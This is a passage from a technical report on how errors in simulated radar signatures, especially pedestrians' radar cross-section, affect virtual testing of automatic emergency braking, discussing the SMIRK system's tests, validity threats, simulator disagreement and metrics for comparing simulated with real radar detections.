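The more realistic detection rate made no difference when the child was straight ahead. Near one edge of the field of view, the first detection came 3.0 seconds later on average, and near the other edge 2.2 seconds later. Part of this delay arose because the ideal model's field of view was too wide at these angles. When the field of view's shape was fitted to the measurements, the delay shrank to between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds. The measured rates combine the effects of the dummy's RCS, the antenna and the software, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the RCS. Still, a model that always detects the child is fine for a test with the child straight ahead, but may be much too optimistic when the car turns at a junction.

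### Fluctuating echoes and late tracks

A single detection distance is a simplification, because the echo fluctuates and most systems need more than one detection before they brake. The radar model used by Maschke and colleagues, for example, reports an object only after detecting it for 0.1 seconds.

Suppose a tracker requires three detections in a row and the radar updates every 50 milliseconds. A simulated pedestrian has an average signal-to-noise ratio of 100, which means a 91% chance of detection per frame in the textbook model with one false alarm per 10,000 cells. On average, the tracker confirms the pedestrian after 3.6 frames, or 0.18 seconds. If the real pedestrian's echo is 8 dB weaker, the chance per frame is 58% and confirmation takes 9.9 frames, or 0.49 seconds. The car covers an additional 7 m in that time at 80 km/h. (This ignores that the echo gets stronger as the car approaches,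 which shortens the real delay somewhat.)

The effect of such a delay depends on how much room the car has left. In the braking example, the real car can brake more than a second late at 50 km/h and still stop in time. At 70 km/h it has only 1.6 m to spare, which it covers in 0.08 seconds. If it misses the pedestrian in two frames, it brakes 0.1 seconds late and hits them at 8 km/h. A test this close to the limit can pass on one run and fail on the next even with a perfect catalogue entry.

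Repeating the test shows how often chance changes the result, but not whether the average is wrong. All of SMIRK's pedestrians share one signature, so an error in it would affect every pedestrian scenario in the same direction, no matter how many scenarios the developers ran.

### Signatures that are too weak

In the braking example, if the signature is 8 dB too weak, the simulated car can stop only from speeds up to 55 km/h, while the real car can stop from up to 72 km/h. Between these speeds, the simulated car fails tests that the real car would pass.

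A false failure is safer than a false pass, but it can still do harm. The team might lower the detection threshold to fix a problem that doesn't exist, which would make the car brake for more false alarms. The team might also stop trusting the simulator and dismiss a real failure as another artefact.

The consequences are reversed for objects that the car should ignore. For example, a test might check whether the car drives past a metal sign without braking. If the sign's RCS is too low, the simulated radar may never detect it, and the system passes a test that it would fail with a real radar. The same applies to basic shapes if the test is whether the car ignores them.

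An error in one object's signature can also hide or uncover another object. In the earlier masking example, a parked car's echo raised the detection threshold so far that the radar missed the pedestrian beside it. If the pedestrian wrongly has the car's signature, the parked car contributes only 0.18 times the pedestrian's echo to the threshold, and the masking disappears. With an error of 8 dB, the car would still contribute 1.8 times the pedestrian's echo, so the radar would still miss the pedestrian. The result changes abruptly when the pedestrian's echo rises above the threshold, rather than gradually with the fourth root of the RCS.

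Software that uses the strength of the echo directly is another exception. Engert and colleagues developed a check that calculates the echo a vehicle should produce, given a neural network's estimate of its position, size and heading. The check compares this echo with the measured points, including their strength, and corrects the heading if they don't match. On 1,192 real radar frames, it reduced the average heading error by about 19%. In a simulator with wrong signatures, such a check could reject a correct estimate or accept a wrong one even at 10 m, where detection is not in doubt.

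### Early evidence from a sensitivity analysis

One can find out which errors matter in practice by varying the parameters of a radar model and observing how much the result changes. Ngo, Bauer and Resch did this in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020). They recorded a car driving a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar and rebuilt the scene in CARLA with their own radar model. They then clustered both sets of detections with k-means and measured the error as the distance between the real and simulated cluster centres.

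They varied six parameters at once:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Mean RCS | −10 to 10 dBsm |
| Maximum antenna gain | 10 to 25 dB |
| Overall system loss | 0 to 20 dB |
| Noise figure (noise added by the receiver) | 10 to 20 dB |
| Standard deviation of the random noise | 0 to 8 dB |
| Offset of the detection probability | −5 to 5 |

The team simulated 390 combinations and used a statistical method called FAST to divide the variation in the result among the parameters. For each parameter, FAST gives a first-order index, which is the share of the variation that the parameter causes by itself, and a total index, which also includes its interactions with other parameters. The team ran the analysis separately on the smallest, average and largest error in each simulation.

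None of the six parameters dominated. The two noise parameters each accounted for 10 to 20% on their own. Interactions were strong throughout, so the team concluded that no parameter could be neglected.

The radar equation and the detection threshold suggest that the effect of RCS depends strongly on the other parameters. A 10 dB increase in RCS changes little if the echo is already far above the noise, but it can determine whether the radar detects the car if the antenna gain is low and the losses are high. An RCS tolerance therefore applies only to a specified radar and scenario.

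The results of Ngo, Bauer and Resch are only weak evidence that the RCS matters little at long range. The RCS had its smallest effect in the analysis of the largest errors, which they associate with long distances. System loss had a relatively large effect in the same analysis, and they suspect that its upper limit was too high. But in their version of the radar equation, raising the RCS by 1 dB strengthens the echo as much as raising the loss by 1 dB weakens it. Both varied over 20 dB, so their effects should be about equal. Perhaps 390 simulations, or 65 per parameter, were too few to separate the two effects, or the program treats the RCS and the loss differently from the equation.

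The study also included only vehicles and tested nothing beyond the clustering algorithm. A half-metre error in a cluster's centre may not affect braking, and cluster centres can't be compared when a pedestrian produces no cluster.

### Tracking a pedestrian with two radar models

A study at Chalmers University of Technology and the car supplier Aptiv did include pedestrians. *Digital Twin-Based Simulated Automotive Radar for Virtual Testing* (Karadag, 2024) compared real and simulated versions of a scenario from Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer programme for car safety ratings. In the scenario, a pedestrian walks out from behind two parked cars. For the real tests, a robot on a Swedish proving ground pulled an adult or child dummy across the road on a rope while a car with two front radars approached at 15 or 30 km/h.

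The CarMaker simulation used a digital map of the track and the recorded movements of the car and the dummy. It ran with two of CarMaker's radar models. The simpler "HiFi" model outputs an object list, while the ray-tracing model outputs detections, which a tracker turned into an object. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference in metres between the dummy's position in the simulated and real radar data, with the simpler model first. The last column gives the average error in the simulated car's position along the road.

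| Test | Dummy, across the road | Dummy, along the road | Car, along the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h, adult | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 15 km/h, child | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 30 km/h, adult | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 30 km/h, child | 0.10 / 0.11 | 3.63 / 3.60 | 3.86 |

The ray-tracing model was closer to the real data in seven of the eight comparisons, by 2 to 17 cm. At 30 km/h, a car covers 17 cm in 0.02 seconds, so these differences would hardly affect braking. The 3.6 m error in the last test probably has little to do with radar, because the simulated car accelerated too late and was itself 3.86 m out of place.

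The more important difference is when each model first detected the dummy. The simpler model didn't detect it while it was behind the parked cars, whereas the ray-tracing model detected it at about the same time as the real radar. In a presentation of the study, Karadag attributes the difference to object merging, in which a low-resolution radar model combines the dummy and the parked cars into one object. In a braking test, this merging would delay the simulated car's reaction and make the simulation too pessimistic. A table of position errors doesn't show the delay well, because a position error can only be calculated once the model has detected the object.

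The study didn't vary the dummy's RCS, and its method could have hidden an error in it. To remove clutter from the ray-traced data, Karadag discarded weak detections, using a lower threshold for the child than for the adult because a child reflects less. If the simulated child's echo had been several decibels too weak, a slightly lower threshold could have compensated for it. A real car can't set its threshold to suit a pedestrian it hasn't yet detected. Karadag also adjusted the tracker separately for each test, and the tracker smoothed each position using later measurements, which a car in traffic wouldn't have yet.

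Karadag varied some other settings in the easiest test, the adult at 15 km/h. Tripling the noise bandwidth left the errors unchanged. In theory this raises the noise by 4.8 dB, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio as much as reducing the pedestrian's RCS by 4.8 dB. The radar on a slow car close to an adult may receive a much stronger signal than it needs, as in the braking example at 50 km/h. But a simulated wind of 60 km/h changed the car's movement, and the dummy's position error across the road rose from 0.21 to 0.64 m.

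### From the sensor to the brakes

The study by Maschke and colleagues examines how sensor errors affect whether a collision happens, though only for cars. They took 1,589 rear-end crashes from a German accident database and simulated each with their emergency braking function. With an ideal radar, the function prevented 32.3% of the crashes. With a radar model that sometimes missed objects and measured distance and speed less accurately, it prevented a median of 26.7% over 1,000 repetitions, and individual repetitions varied by almost 8 percentage points.

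The better sensor model removed about one in six of the successes. In most crashes the choice of model didn't change the outcome, partly because the function braked too late to prevent two thirds of them even with perfect data. Where the outcome did change, the car still braked with the better model, but not early or hard enough to avoid the crash.

The radar model ignores differences in RCS, and Maschke and colleagues leave adapting it to different types of objects for future work. The experiment shows that errors at the sensor can change verdicts, but it doesn't show how large an RCS error would have to be to change one.

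*Statistical Evaluation of Radar Simulation Models Towards Real Data* (Wikman and Nilsen, 2025) compared a radar model at Volvo Cars with recordings of a car approaching a slower car and of a cyclist emerging from behind parked vehicles. The simulated radar tended to produce more detections than the real one. Extra detections make it easier for a tracker to confirm an object, so a model with this bias is more likely to cause false passes than false failures. However, the scenarios included no pedestrians, and the number of detections depends on more than the RCS.

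No published study seems to have varied a pedestrian's RCS and measured the effect on braking. *Enhancing Urban AEB Systems* (Wang, Iatropoulos and colleagues, 2024) comes close. It starts from Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests and determines how much error a braking system tolerates under different conditions, but it varies distance-measurement error and road grip, not echo strength. The missing experiment would be simple to run. A tester would shift the RCS in a set of pedestrian scenarios from −10 to +10 dB in 2 dB steps and record the step at which each verdict changes. Until someone does this for a given system, calculations like the one above are the best available guide to how wrong its catalogue can be before a verdict changes.

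## What threatens the conclusions drawn from a simulated test?

Even if a simulated car brakes in every pedestrian test, the results may show little about its radar. For example, the braking system SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision, but the published results don't show whether the radar reported it on time.

### How SMIRK works

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Swedish research project built SMIRK together with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use. The researchers followed AMLAS, a University of York method for machine-learning components that prescribes 34 documents, from requirements to test results.

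SMIRK runs only in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, warns against ever using it in a real vehicle. SMIRK is intended only for a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

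1. The radar detects and tracks an object, and the software calculates the time to collision (TTC).
2. If the TTC is below 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network called YOLOv5, which looks for a pedestrian.
3. If the network finds one, an anomaly detector checks the image. This second network has learned to compress and reconstruct the training images, and it reconstructs unfamiliar objects poorly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the object.
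4. A set of rules filters out physically implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. The car brakes at full power.

A rejection is final, even if the object looks normal in later images. The anomaly detector works only on objects at least 10 m away because it proved unreliable at close range.

Pro-SiVIC's object catalogue supplied eight pedestrians (six adults in casual or business clothes, a male construction worker and a boy) and five basic shapes (a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder). The team gave all eight pedestrians the catalogue's radar signature for human bodies, so the boy reflected like an adult. All five shapes had the same simple spherical signature, although the signatures of real metal shapes of equal size can differ by up to 94 dB.

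### What the team tested

The team first tested the two image networks without the radar. They trained the networks on images of three pedestrians and the cylinder, and kept other figures and shapes for the tests. The final check used 208,884 images of a businesswoman, the boy, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
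|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false detections. But it also rejected correct detections of pedestrians. Over all distances, it added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were in images of men. The only man in this set was the construction worker, so the cause may be his clothes, since the network was trained on people in casual and business dress.

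The team then tested the whole system. They chose 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations of starting point, distance, pedestrian, walking speed, direction and car speed, so that every pair of values would occur together at least once. They chose another 13 in the same way from 324 combinations with a basic shape in place of the pedestrian. These 38 scenarios used six of the eight pedestrians and four of the five shapes. The team also ran a variant of each scenario with all numbers shifted randomly by up to 10%.

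SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, at the first image for which the radar reported a time to collision below 4 seconds, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In scenario 5, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car driving at 58 km/h, which barely slowed down before the impact. In scenario 9, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and the car braked from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. The variants also passed.

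Borg and colleagues list the shared signatures as a threat to validity and acknowledge that more elaborate ones might have changed the system test results. They add that anyone can judge how realistic a simulated person looks, but judging the radar signature takes a sensor expert.

### What the signatures could have changed

The signatures could not have affected the results of the image tests, because both networks use only camera images. In the system tests, the signatures could have affected whether and when the radar detected an object, and how accurately it measured the object's position and speed.

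The published timing results would not reveal a late radar detection. Borg and colleagues define the trigger time as the moment the radar first reports a time to collision below 4 seconds. The delay they report, from that moment to the start of braking, was zero in all 25 scenarios. If the radar had detected a pedestrian two seconds late, the trigger and the braking would both have come two seconds late, and the delay would still have been zero.

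The requirement has the same gap, because SMIRK must recognise a pedestrian only when the radar reports a TTC below 4 seconds. If the radar misses a pedestrian, SMIRK can miss them too without violating the requirement. No scenario deliberately delayed or suppressed a radar detection.

In scenario 5, the radar or the simulated brakes may have responded late. The time to collision (TTC) was about one second from the start, so the radar should have triggered at once. If the pedestrian ran at 3 m/s, the faster of the two speeds in the test plan, braking at 8 m/s² from the start would have cut the car's speed from 16 to 3.4 m/s before the impact. The recorded speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s, which takes about a thousandth of a second at that deceleration. If the recorded delay of zero is correct, the image networks can't be the cause, so either the radar triggered almost a second late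 or the simulated brakes responded late. Weak brakes could explain scenario 9, but they can't explain why the car barely slowed in scenario 5.

The other published figures don't settle the question, because the results table gives no trigger distances and doesn't match the list of scenarios. In 13 of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car's initial speed is outside the speed class given in the list. Scenario 6, for example, is listed in the 15 to 20 m/s class, but the car started at 3.73 m/s. Readers should be able to check both the speeds and the trigger times with the public test scripts.

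### False passes and false failures

A wrong signature can cause a false pass or its opposite, a false failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the results false confidence and false alarms. For a system like SMIRK, the direction of the error depends on what the test is meant to show:

| Simulated echo | Test of whether the car brakes for a pedestrian | Test of whether it ignores a harmless object |
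|---|---|---|
| Too strong | False pass | False failure |
| Too weak | False failure | False pass |

The SMIRK team rated both hazards as serious. Failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal, but the driver may still brake. Ghost braking, meaning emergency braking when no pedestrian is present, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

If a team doesn't know an object's true signature, it can choose one that makes the test harder. Pedestrians then get an echo at the weak end of the measured range, and objects that the car should ignore get a strong one. This causes more false failures but makes a pass more convincing.

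The overall rate of agreement between simulation and reality can hide false passes. Suppose a team runs 100 tests in both settings, and 80 pass in both, 12 fail in both, 5 pass only in simulation and 3 pass only in reality. The verdicts match in 92% of cases, but 5 of the 17 tests that failed in reality (29%) passed in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all four counts.

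### Four kinds of validity

Researchers often group threats to a conclusion by which of four kinds of validity they weaken. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It has internal validity if the result has the cause the testers assume, and external validity if the result holds for other people, places and systems. A conclusion has statistical validity if the number and variety of the tests support the stated confidence.

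The table applies this scheme to SMIRK. "Documented" means the developers reported the problem in the SMIRK paper or an earlier study. "Inferred" means the problem follows from the design or the published numbers, but nobody has shown that it changed a result.

| Threat | Validity | Likely error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pass criterion ignores late radar detections and collisions | Construct | False pass | Inferred |
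| Radar failures are absent or unrelated to camera failures | Construct | Mostly false pass | Inferred |
| The signature reveals the type of object | Internal | False pass | Shared signatures documented, effect inferred |
| The simulation and the software share assumptions | Internal | False pass | Inferred |
| The verdict depends on the simulator | Internal | Either | Documented for SMIRK's predecessor |
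| The harmless objects lack variety | External | False pass | Documented |
| Results for mannequins or vehicles are applied to people | External | Vehicles: false pass; mannequins: either | Inferred |
| Many scenarios contain only two signatures | Statistical | Too much confidence | Shared signatures documented, effect inferred |

### Construct validity: what counts as a pass

SMIRK passed a pedestrian scenario if it started to brake, so the two collisions counted as passes. This criterion suits the safety case, which covers only the machine-learning component, because even a perfect image network can't prevent every collision. But "all tests passed" doesn't mean that the car avoided every pedestrian.

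Testers can check for this problem by comparing the trigger time with the true time to collision (TTC), which is available from the simulator. If the true TTC falls below 4 seconds at 2.0 seconds into the run and the radar reports this at 2.8 seconds, the radar is 0.8 seconds late. The remedy is to set a limit for this delay and to report avoided collisions separately.

The tests also assume that sensor failures are rare or unrelated. SMIRK brakes only if both the radar and the camera software detect the pedestrian. The probability of this is

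$$P(\text{brake}) = P(R)\,P(C \mid R)$$

where $P(R)$ is the probability that the radar reports the pedestrian in time, and $P(C \mid R)$ is the probability that the camera software then recognises them. If the simulated radar never fails, $P(R)$ is 1 and the test measures only the camera software. With a real radar that reports 95% of pedestrians in time and camera software that recognises 95% of those, the car would brake for only 90%.

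Ghost braking requires both sensors to be wrong at once. If each makes such an error in 1% of situations and the errors are independent, they coincide in 0.01%. If the errors always share a cause, they coincide in 1%, a hundred times as often. A roadside statue, for example, could cause both errors by producing a strong echo and looking like a person.

A simulation can reproduce one sensor's difficulty with a target but omit another's, even when the two would occur together in reality. Beyond 80 m, which is outside the required range, SMIRK's image software detected the simulated boy in only 76% of images because he covered so few pixels. A real child also tends to produce a weaker radar echo than an adult, but the simulation did not reproduce this effect.

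A team can check whether camera and radar failures are related by counting how often both sensors miss the same person in real recordings. In the simulation, it can delay or delete radar detections and let a single cause, such as a parked car or heavy rain, affect both sensors.

### Internal validity: passing for the wrong reason

In SMIRK's tests, all pedestrians have one radar signature and all shapes have another, so the signature reveals which type of object is in front of the car. If the two signatures differ in average strength, software that reads the echo could separate them almost perfectly with a single threshold and no image. This rule would fail on a real road, because some metal objects reflect about as strongly as a person. Machine-learning researchers call this problem label leakage, which means that the test data contain a clue to the right answer that is missing in real use.

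SMIRK's image networks can't use this clue, but the software passes the radar signature and the image to the component that runs the anomaly detector, which forwards everything it has to the rule-based check. The published examples of rules concern the laws of physics, and there is no sign that any rule uses echo strength. The leak is therefore only a possibility in SMIRK, but it would be a serious problem in a system that trains one network on radar and camera data together.

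The signature can also affect the results indirectly. If the shapes reflect less than the pedestrians, the radar detects them later, so the network typically evaluates them at closer range. This difference in distance may make shapes and pedestrians easier or harder to tell apart.

A simple check is to swap the signatures, so that the cube reflects like a person and the person like a sphere, and see whether any result changes. The fix is to give each type of object a range of signatures that overlap between types as much as they do in reality.

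Another threat arises when the simulation and the software under test share an assumption. SMIRK's TTC calculation assumes constant motion, and every simulated pedestrian walks in a straight line at constant speed, so the assumption is always true until the car brakes. Real pedestrians stop at the kerb or start to run. At 70 km/h, a TTC of 4 seconds corresponds to 78 m, so a real version of SMIRK might brake at full power for someone who was about to stop.

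A simulated radar test can mislead when the radar model and the tracker share a wrong assumption. Suppose a team writes both on the assumption that a pedestrian produces one detection per frame, with random misses. The tracker will work well in the simulation, but a real pedestrian may produce three detections in one frame and none in the next ten.

Independent testers don't solve this problem if they use the same simulator. Engineers from a different company ran SMIRK's final image tests with pedestrians the networks hadn't seen, but the same software drew the pedestrians for both training and testing. Real recordings are the best check. If a team has none, one group can write the radar model and another the tracker, each using different measurements.

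### When another simulator gives another verdict

The same software can pass in one simulator and fail in another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with PeVi, the system on which SMIRK's design is based. PeVi warns the driver about pedestrians but doesn't brake. The team tested it in Pro-SiVIC and in PreScan, another commercial simulator, on a nearly identical empty road.

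In each simulator, a search algorithm generated 400 scenarios that ended in a collision or a near miss. The team then repeated them in the other simulator. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios, but only 78 of these failures (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 failures in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan. Running the PreScan scenarios only in Pro-SiVIC would have missed two thirds of the failures, although without road tests nobody knows which simulator was right.

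Time to collision (TTC), which SMIRK uses as its trigger, was the least consistent of the three measurements. The lowest TTC in a run differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios that the team repeated in PreScan, and in 30% of the PreScan scenarios repeated in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi records a TTC of 4 seconds if the sensor never detects the pedestrian or the pedestrian stays far away, so many of these large differences may mean that only one of the simulated sensors detected the pedestrian. The distance between the pedestrian and the warning area in front of the car was much more consistent.

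The team lists camera optics, sensor resolution and the pedestrians' radar cross-section (RCS) among the variables it didn't control. The team can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the RCS, because the simulators also moved cars and pedestrians differently. PeVi also lost about 20% of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, so the team ran each of those scenarios 20 times and used the most frequent result.

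One remedy is to use more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes many false failures, but it can't reveal a false pass, and it discards a genuine failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) predicted failures better by combining two simulators than by using either alone. However, it tested lane keeping, and it checked its predictions against a third simulation, a digital twin.

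Agreement between simulators is also weak evidence if they share a flaw. Two simulators that give every pedestrian the same wrong radar signature can agree perfectly. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn about such dependencies and recommend comparison with physical tests. Few researchers have made these comparisons for radar; only 10 of the 235 studies in the Lambertenghi review focus specifically on radar perception.

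### External validity: other objects and real people

SMIRK's tests contain few of the objects that a car should ignore. Nothing appears on the simulated road unless a script puts it there, and no script included a road sign, a deer or a bin bag. Borg and colleagues report this limit and say that how to specify such negative examples for simulated data is an open question. They also found that the network learned to distinguish people from basic shapes only after they added images of cylinders to the training data. Its success with cubes and cones is therefore weak evidence that it would ignore a deer.

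The simulated radar scenes were simple, with one object at a time and no guardrails or manhole covers. The likely error is a false pass, since the tests can't reveal ghost braking for objects they don't contain. To check this, a team can collect the objects that trigger false alarms in real radar recordings and count how many its simulated tests include. It can then add the missing ones to the catalogue, with measured signatures.

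Results for one kind of target may also not hold for another. Much of the evidence on radar models comes from tests with vehicles, whose echoes are usually far stronger than a person's. The study of 1,589 German crashes in the previous section, for example, included only rear-end collisions between vehicles. A model that detects cars at the right distance may still overestimate how well the radar detects pedestrians.

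The direction of the error is less clear with mannequins. The Joint Research Centre considers it very important that their radar signatures closely match those of people, and on average they do. But a mannequin without moving arms can be harder to classify than a person, which leads to false failures. A mannequin that stands perfectly still gives a steadier echo than a person, which can lead to false passes. To find out which way the error runs, a team can measure how often the same radar detects mannequins and people of different sizes from the same distances and angles. Until then, the team should state its result for mannequins only.

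SMIRK's safety case avoids part of this problem because it does not cover real roads. One of its steps is the claim that the test environment represents the environment in which the system will operate. For SMIRK both are Pro-SiVIC, so the claim is true almost by definition, and the two signatures are properties of that simulated world. They become errors only when someone applies the results to a real car. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to real systems, but say the work on data and deployment would change the most.

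### Statistical validity: many scenarios, two signatures

SMIRK didn't brake for a shape in any of the 26 runs, including the variants. If these runs were independent random samples of the situations it might meet, we could be 95% confident that it brakes wrongly in at most 11% of those situations. That is a weak guarantee, and the real one is weaker because the runs resemble each other. The variants differ from the originals by at most 10%, and every shape has the same radar signature.

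More scenarios don't compensate for too few signatures. Suppose a team uses simulated pedestrians to estimate the average echo strength of the population. If it measures $k$ different people in $n$ runs in total, spread evenly, the variance of its estimate is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation between people and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between runs with the same person. If $\sigma_p$ is 3 dB and $\sigma_r$ is 8 dB, 50 runs with one person give a standard error of 3.2 dB. Increasing this to 500 runs with the same person reduces the error only to 3.0 dB, but spreading 50 runs over eight people reduces it to about 1.6 dB.

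SMIRK's eight pedestrians look different in camera images but share one radar signature. A results table should therefore state the number of different signatures next to the number of scenarios. To vary the signatures, a team can draw a new one for each run from the range measured for adults and children.

### Is a simple signature enough if the camera decides?

One defense of SMIRK's simple signatures is that its radar only has to detect that something is there, while the camera software identifies it. The echo's exact strength doesn't matter as long as it is well above the detection threshold. Engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, similarly judge a simulator's fidelity by its purpose, and consider some simulators good enough for testing planning but not perception.

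The defence works well for pedestrians on an open road. At 70 km/h, SMIRK starts to brake 78 m before a stationary pedestrian, but the car needs only 24 m to stop at a deceleration of 8 m/s². If the simulated radar can just detect the pedestrian at 78 m and the real echo is 8 dB weaker, the real radar detects the pedestrian at 49 m, and the car stops with 25 m to spare. The echo could be 20 dB weaker before the test result changed. If the pedestrian first appears at 20 m, the echo is 24 dB stronger than at 78 m, so even a large error in the RCS hardly matters.

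The defence is weaker when the radar has less margin, for example if the pedestrian is near the edge of its field of view or next to a parked car. SMIRK's operating conditions exclude other traffic, so its tests provide no evidence about the second case.

The conclusion is also weaker for the shapes. If the radar doesn't report a cube, the car doesn't brake, and the test passes without involving the camera software. Borg and colleagues write that the anomaly detector and its related checks rejected the shapes, which implies that the radar had reported them. Other teams can avoid the problem by counting only runs in which the radar triggered.

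Even so, the spherical signature could hide ghost braking. A metal sphere 1 m across has an RCS of about −1 dBsm, so a radar with a 90% chance of detecting a 0 dBsm object at 100 m would have the same chance of detecting the sphere at 94 m. A metal cone of the same height and width has an RCS of roughly −35 dBsm from the front, which reduces the distance to 13 m. A real cone might therefore first trigger the camera software at less than 10 m, where SMIRK switches off its anomaly detector. The pedestrian network would then have to reject the cone without that check, and cones caused more of its false detections than spheres did. With a spherical signature, the simulated radar detects the cone much earlier, when the anomaly detector can still reject it.

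## How is simulated radar compared with real radar?

Engineers test how closely a simulated radar matches a real one by recording a real drive, rebuilding it in the simulator and comparing the two sets of radar data. Everything except the radar has to be the same in both drives. If the simulated car is half a metre too far forward, all the distances its radar measures are half a metre too short, which looks like an error in the radar model.

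### Rebuilding a real drive

Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021), in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, use the following procedure:

1. Drive the chosen scenario on a proving ground with a radar on one of the cars.
2. Record the position, orientation and velocity of every vehicle with corrected satellite positioning and motion sensors.
3. Move the simulated vehicles along the recorded paths and let the radar model generate detections.
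4. Feed the real and the simulated detections to the same perception software.
5. Compare the detections, and then compare the software's results.

Step 3 can be difficult. For *Evaluation Methodology for Physical Radar Perception Sensor Models Based on On-Road Measurements* (2022), Magosi, Wellershaus and colleagues recorded drives on a closed section of the M86 motorway in Hungary and rebuilt them in CarMaker with a high-precision map of the road. CarMaker normally steers the test car with a model of a human driver that follows a given path only roughly, so the team changed the program to force the car onto the recorded path. Because the simulated motorway had no bridges, signs or roadside barriers, the team used only detections inside a rectangle around the target car.

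### Direct and indirect comparison

Researchers can compare simulated and real radar directly, using the radar data themselves, such as the positions of the detections. They can also compare them indirectly, using what the perception software produces from the data, such as the box that a tracker fits around a car.

Direct and indirect comparisons can each miss errors that the other reveals. Suppose a real radar returns three detections from a car and the simulated one returns eight. If the tracker fits the same box to both, the indirect comparison shows no difference. But if the developers later change the tracker so that it needs five detections to confirm an object, it will confirm the car in simulation but not on the road. A direct comparison would have revealed the extra detections, but not whether they matter, because that depends on the software.

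NVIDIA used only direct comparison to validate the radar model in its simulator DRIVE Sim. It argues that indirect comparison, which goes through the driving software, checks the model only as far as is necessary to trigger the function, which is a low standard. That is a good reason not to rely on indirect comparison alone. However, the result of a braking test depends on what the software does with the data, which direct comparison can't show.

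### The distance between two sets of detections

One common measure is the average distance from each point in one set of detections, or point cloud, to the nearest point in the other. For a real cloud $X$ with $M$ points $x_i$ and a simulated cloud $Y$ with points $y_j$, it is

$$D_{X\to Y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\min_{j}\,\lvert x_i - y_j\rvert$$

The result depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose the real radar returns detections at 30 and 31 m, and the simulated radar returns the same two plus a ghost at 35 m. Every real point has a simulated point in the same place, so $D_{X\to Y}$ is zero. In the other direction, the distances are 0, 0 and 4 m, which average 1.33 m. In a later dissertation, Ngo uses the larger of the two values, here 1.33 m. *RadarGen* averages the two values, which would give 0.67 m.

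Even the two-way version can't show how many detections lie in each place. If the real radar returns three detections at 30 m and one at 32 m, and the simulated radar returns one at 30 m and three at 32 m, the distance is zero both ways. The Wasserstein distance does capture this difference. It treats each cloud as a heap of earth with the same total weight and measures how far, on average, one has to move the earth to turn one heap into the other:

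$$W = \frac{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $x_i$ and $y_j$, and $f_{ij}$ is the weight moved from $x_i$ to $y_j$ in the plan that minimizes the sum of weight times distance. In the example, half the weight has to move 2 m, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 m. For the cloud with the ghost, it is 1.5 m.

Neither measure tests the radar cross-section (RCS) directly. In the study by Ngo and colleagues, each point has two coordinates and a Doppler velocity but no echo strength. A simulated pedestrian whose echo is 8 dB too strong can score perfectly at 15 m, where both radars detect the person easily. The error appears only near the limit of the detection range. Including velocity also makes an error of 1 m/s count as much as an error of 1 m, unless the team rescales the values first.

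A complete miss is even easier to overlook, because the point-cloud distance is undefined when one of the clouds is empty. *RadarGen* therefore calculates it only for objects with at least one real and one simulated point. A pedestrian whom only the simulated radar detects would not affect the average, so a team has to count missed and extra objects separately.

Ngo also trained a neural network to distinguish real point clouds from simulated ones, a measure that doesn't require anyone to choose a formula. The data contained 159,000 clouds from 235 scenarios. If the simulation were perfect, the network would be right about half the time, by chance. It was right 82% of the time, so the radar model had left recognisable traces. The trained network can rate simulated data without a matching real recording, which is useful where nobody can measure exact positions. But its ratings may depend on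 traces that make no difference to braking, and its inputs, too, were only position and velocity.

### Three models and four levels of comparison

Ngo and colleagues showed early on that direct and indirect comparisons can disagree. They compared a real radar with an ideal model, a data-driven model trained on recordings to reproduce how detections spread over a vehicle, and a ray-casting model in CARLA. All targets were vehicles.

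In the first scenario, a car drove a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar. The team scaled the results from 0 to 1, where 0 means no difference from the real radar. The table shows the average of their published values at each of the four levels of comparison.

| Level | What the team compared | Ideal | Data-driven | Ray casting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, overall | Box overlap; combined error in position and number of objects | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
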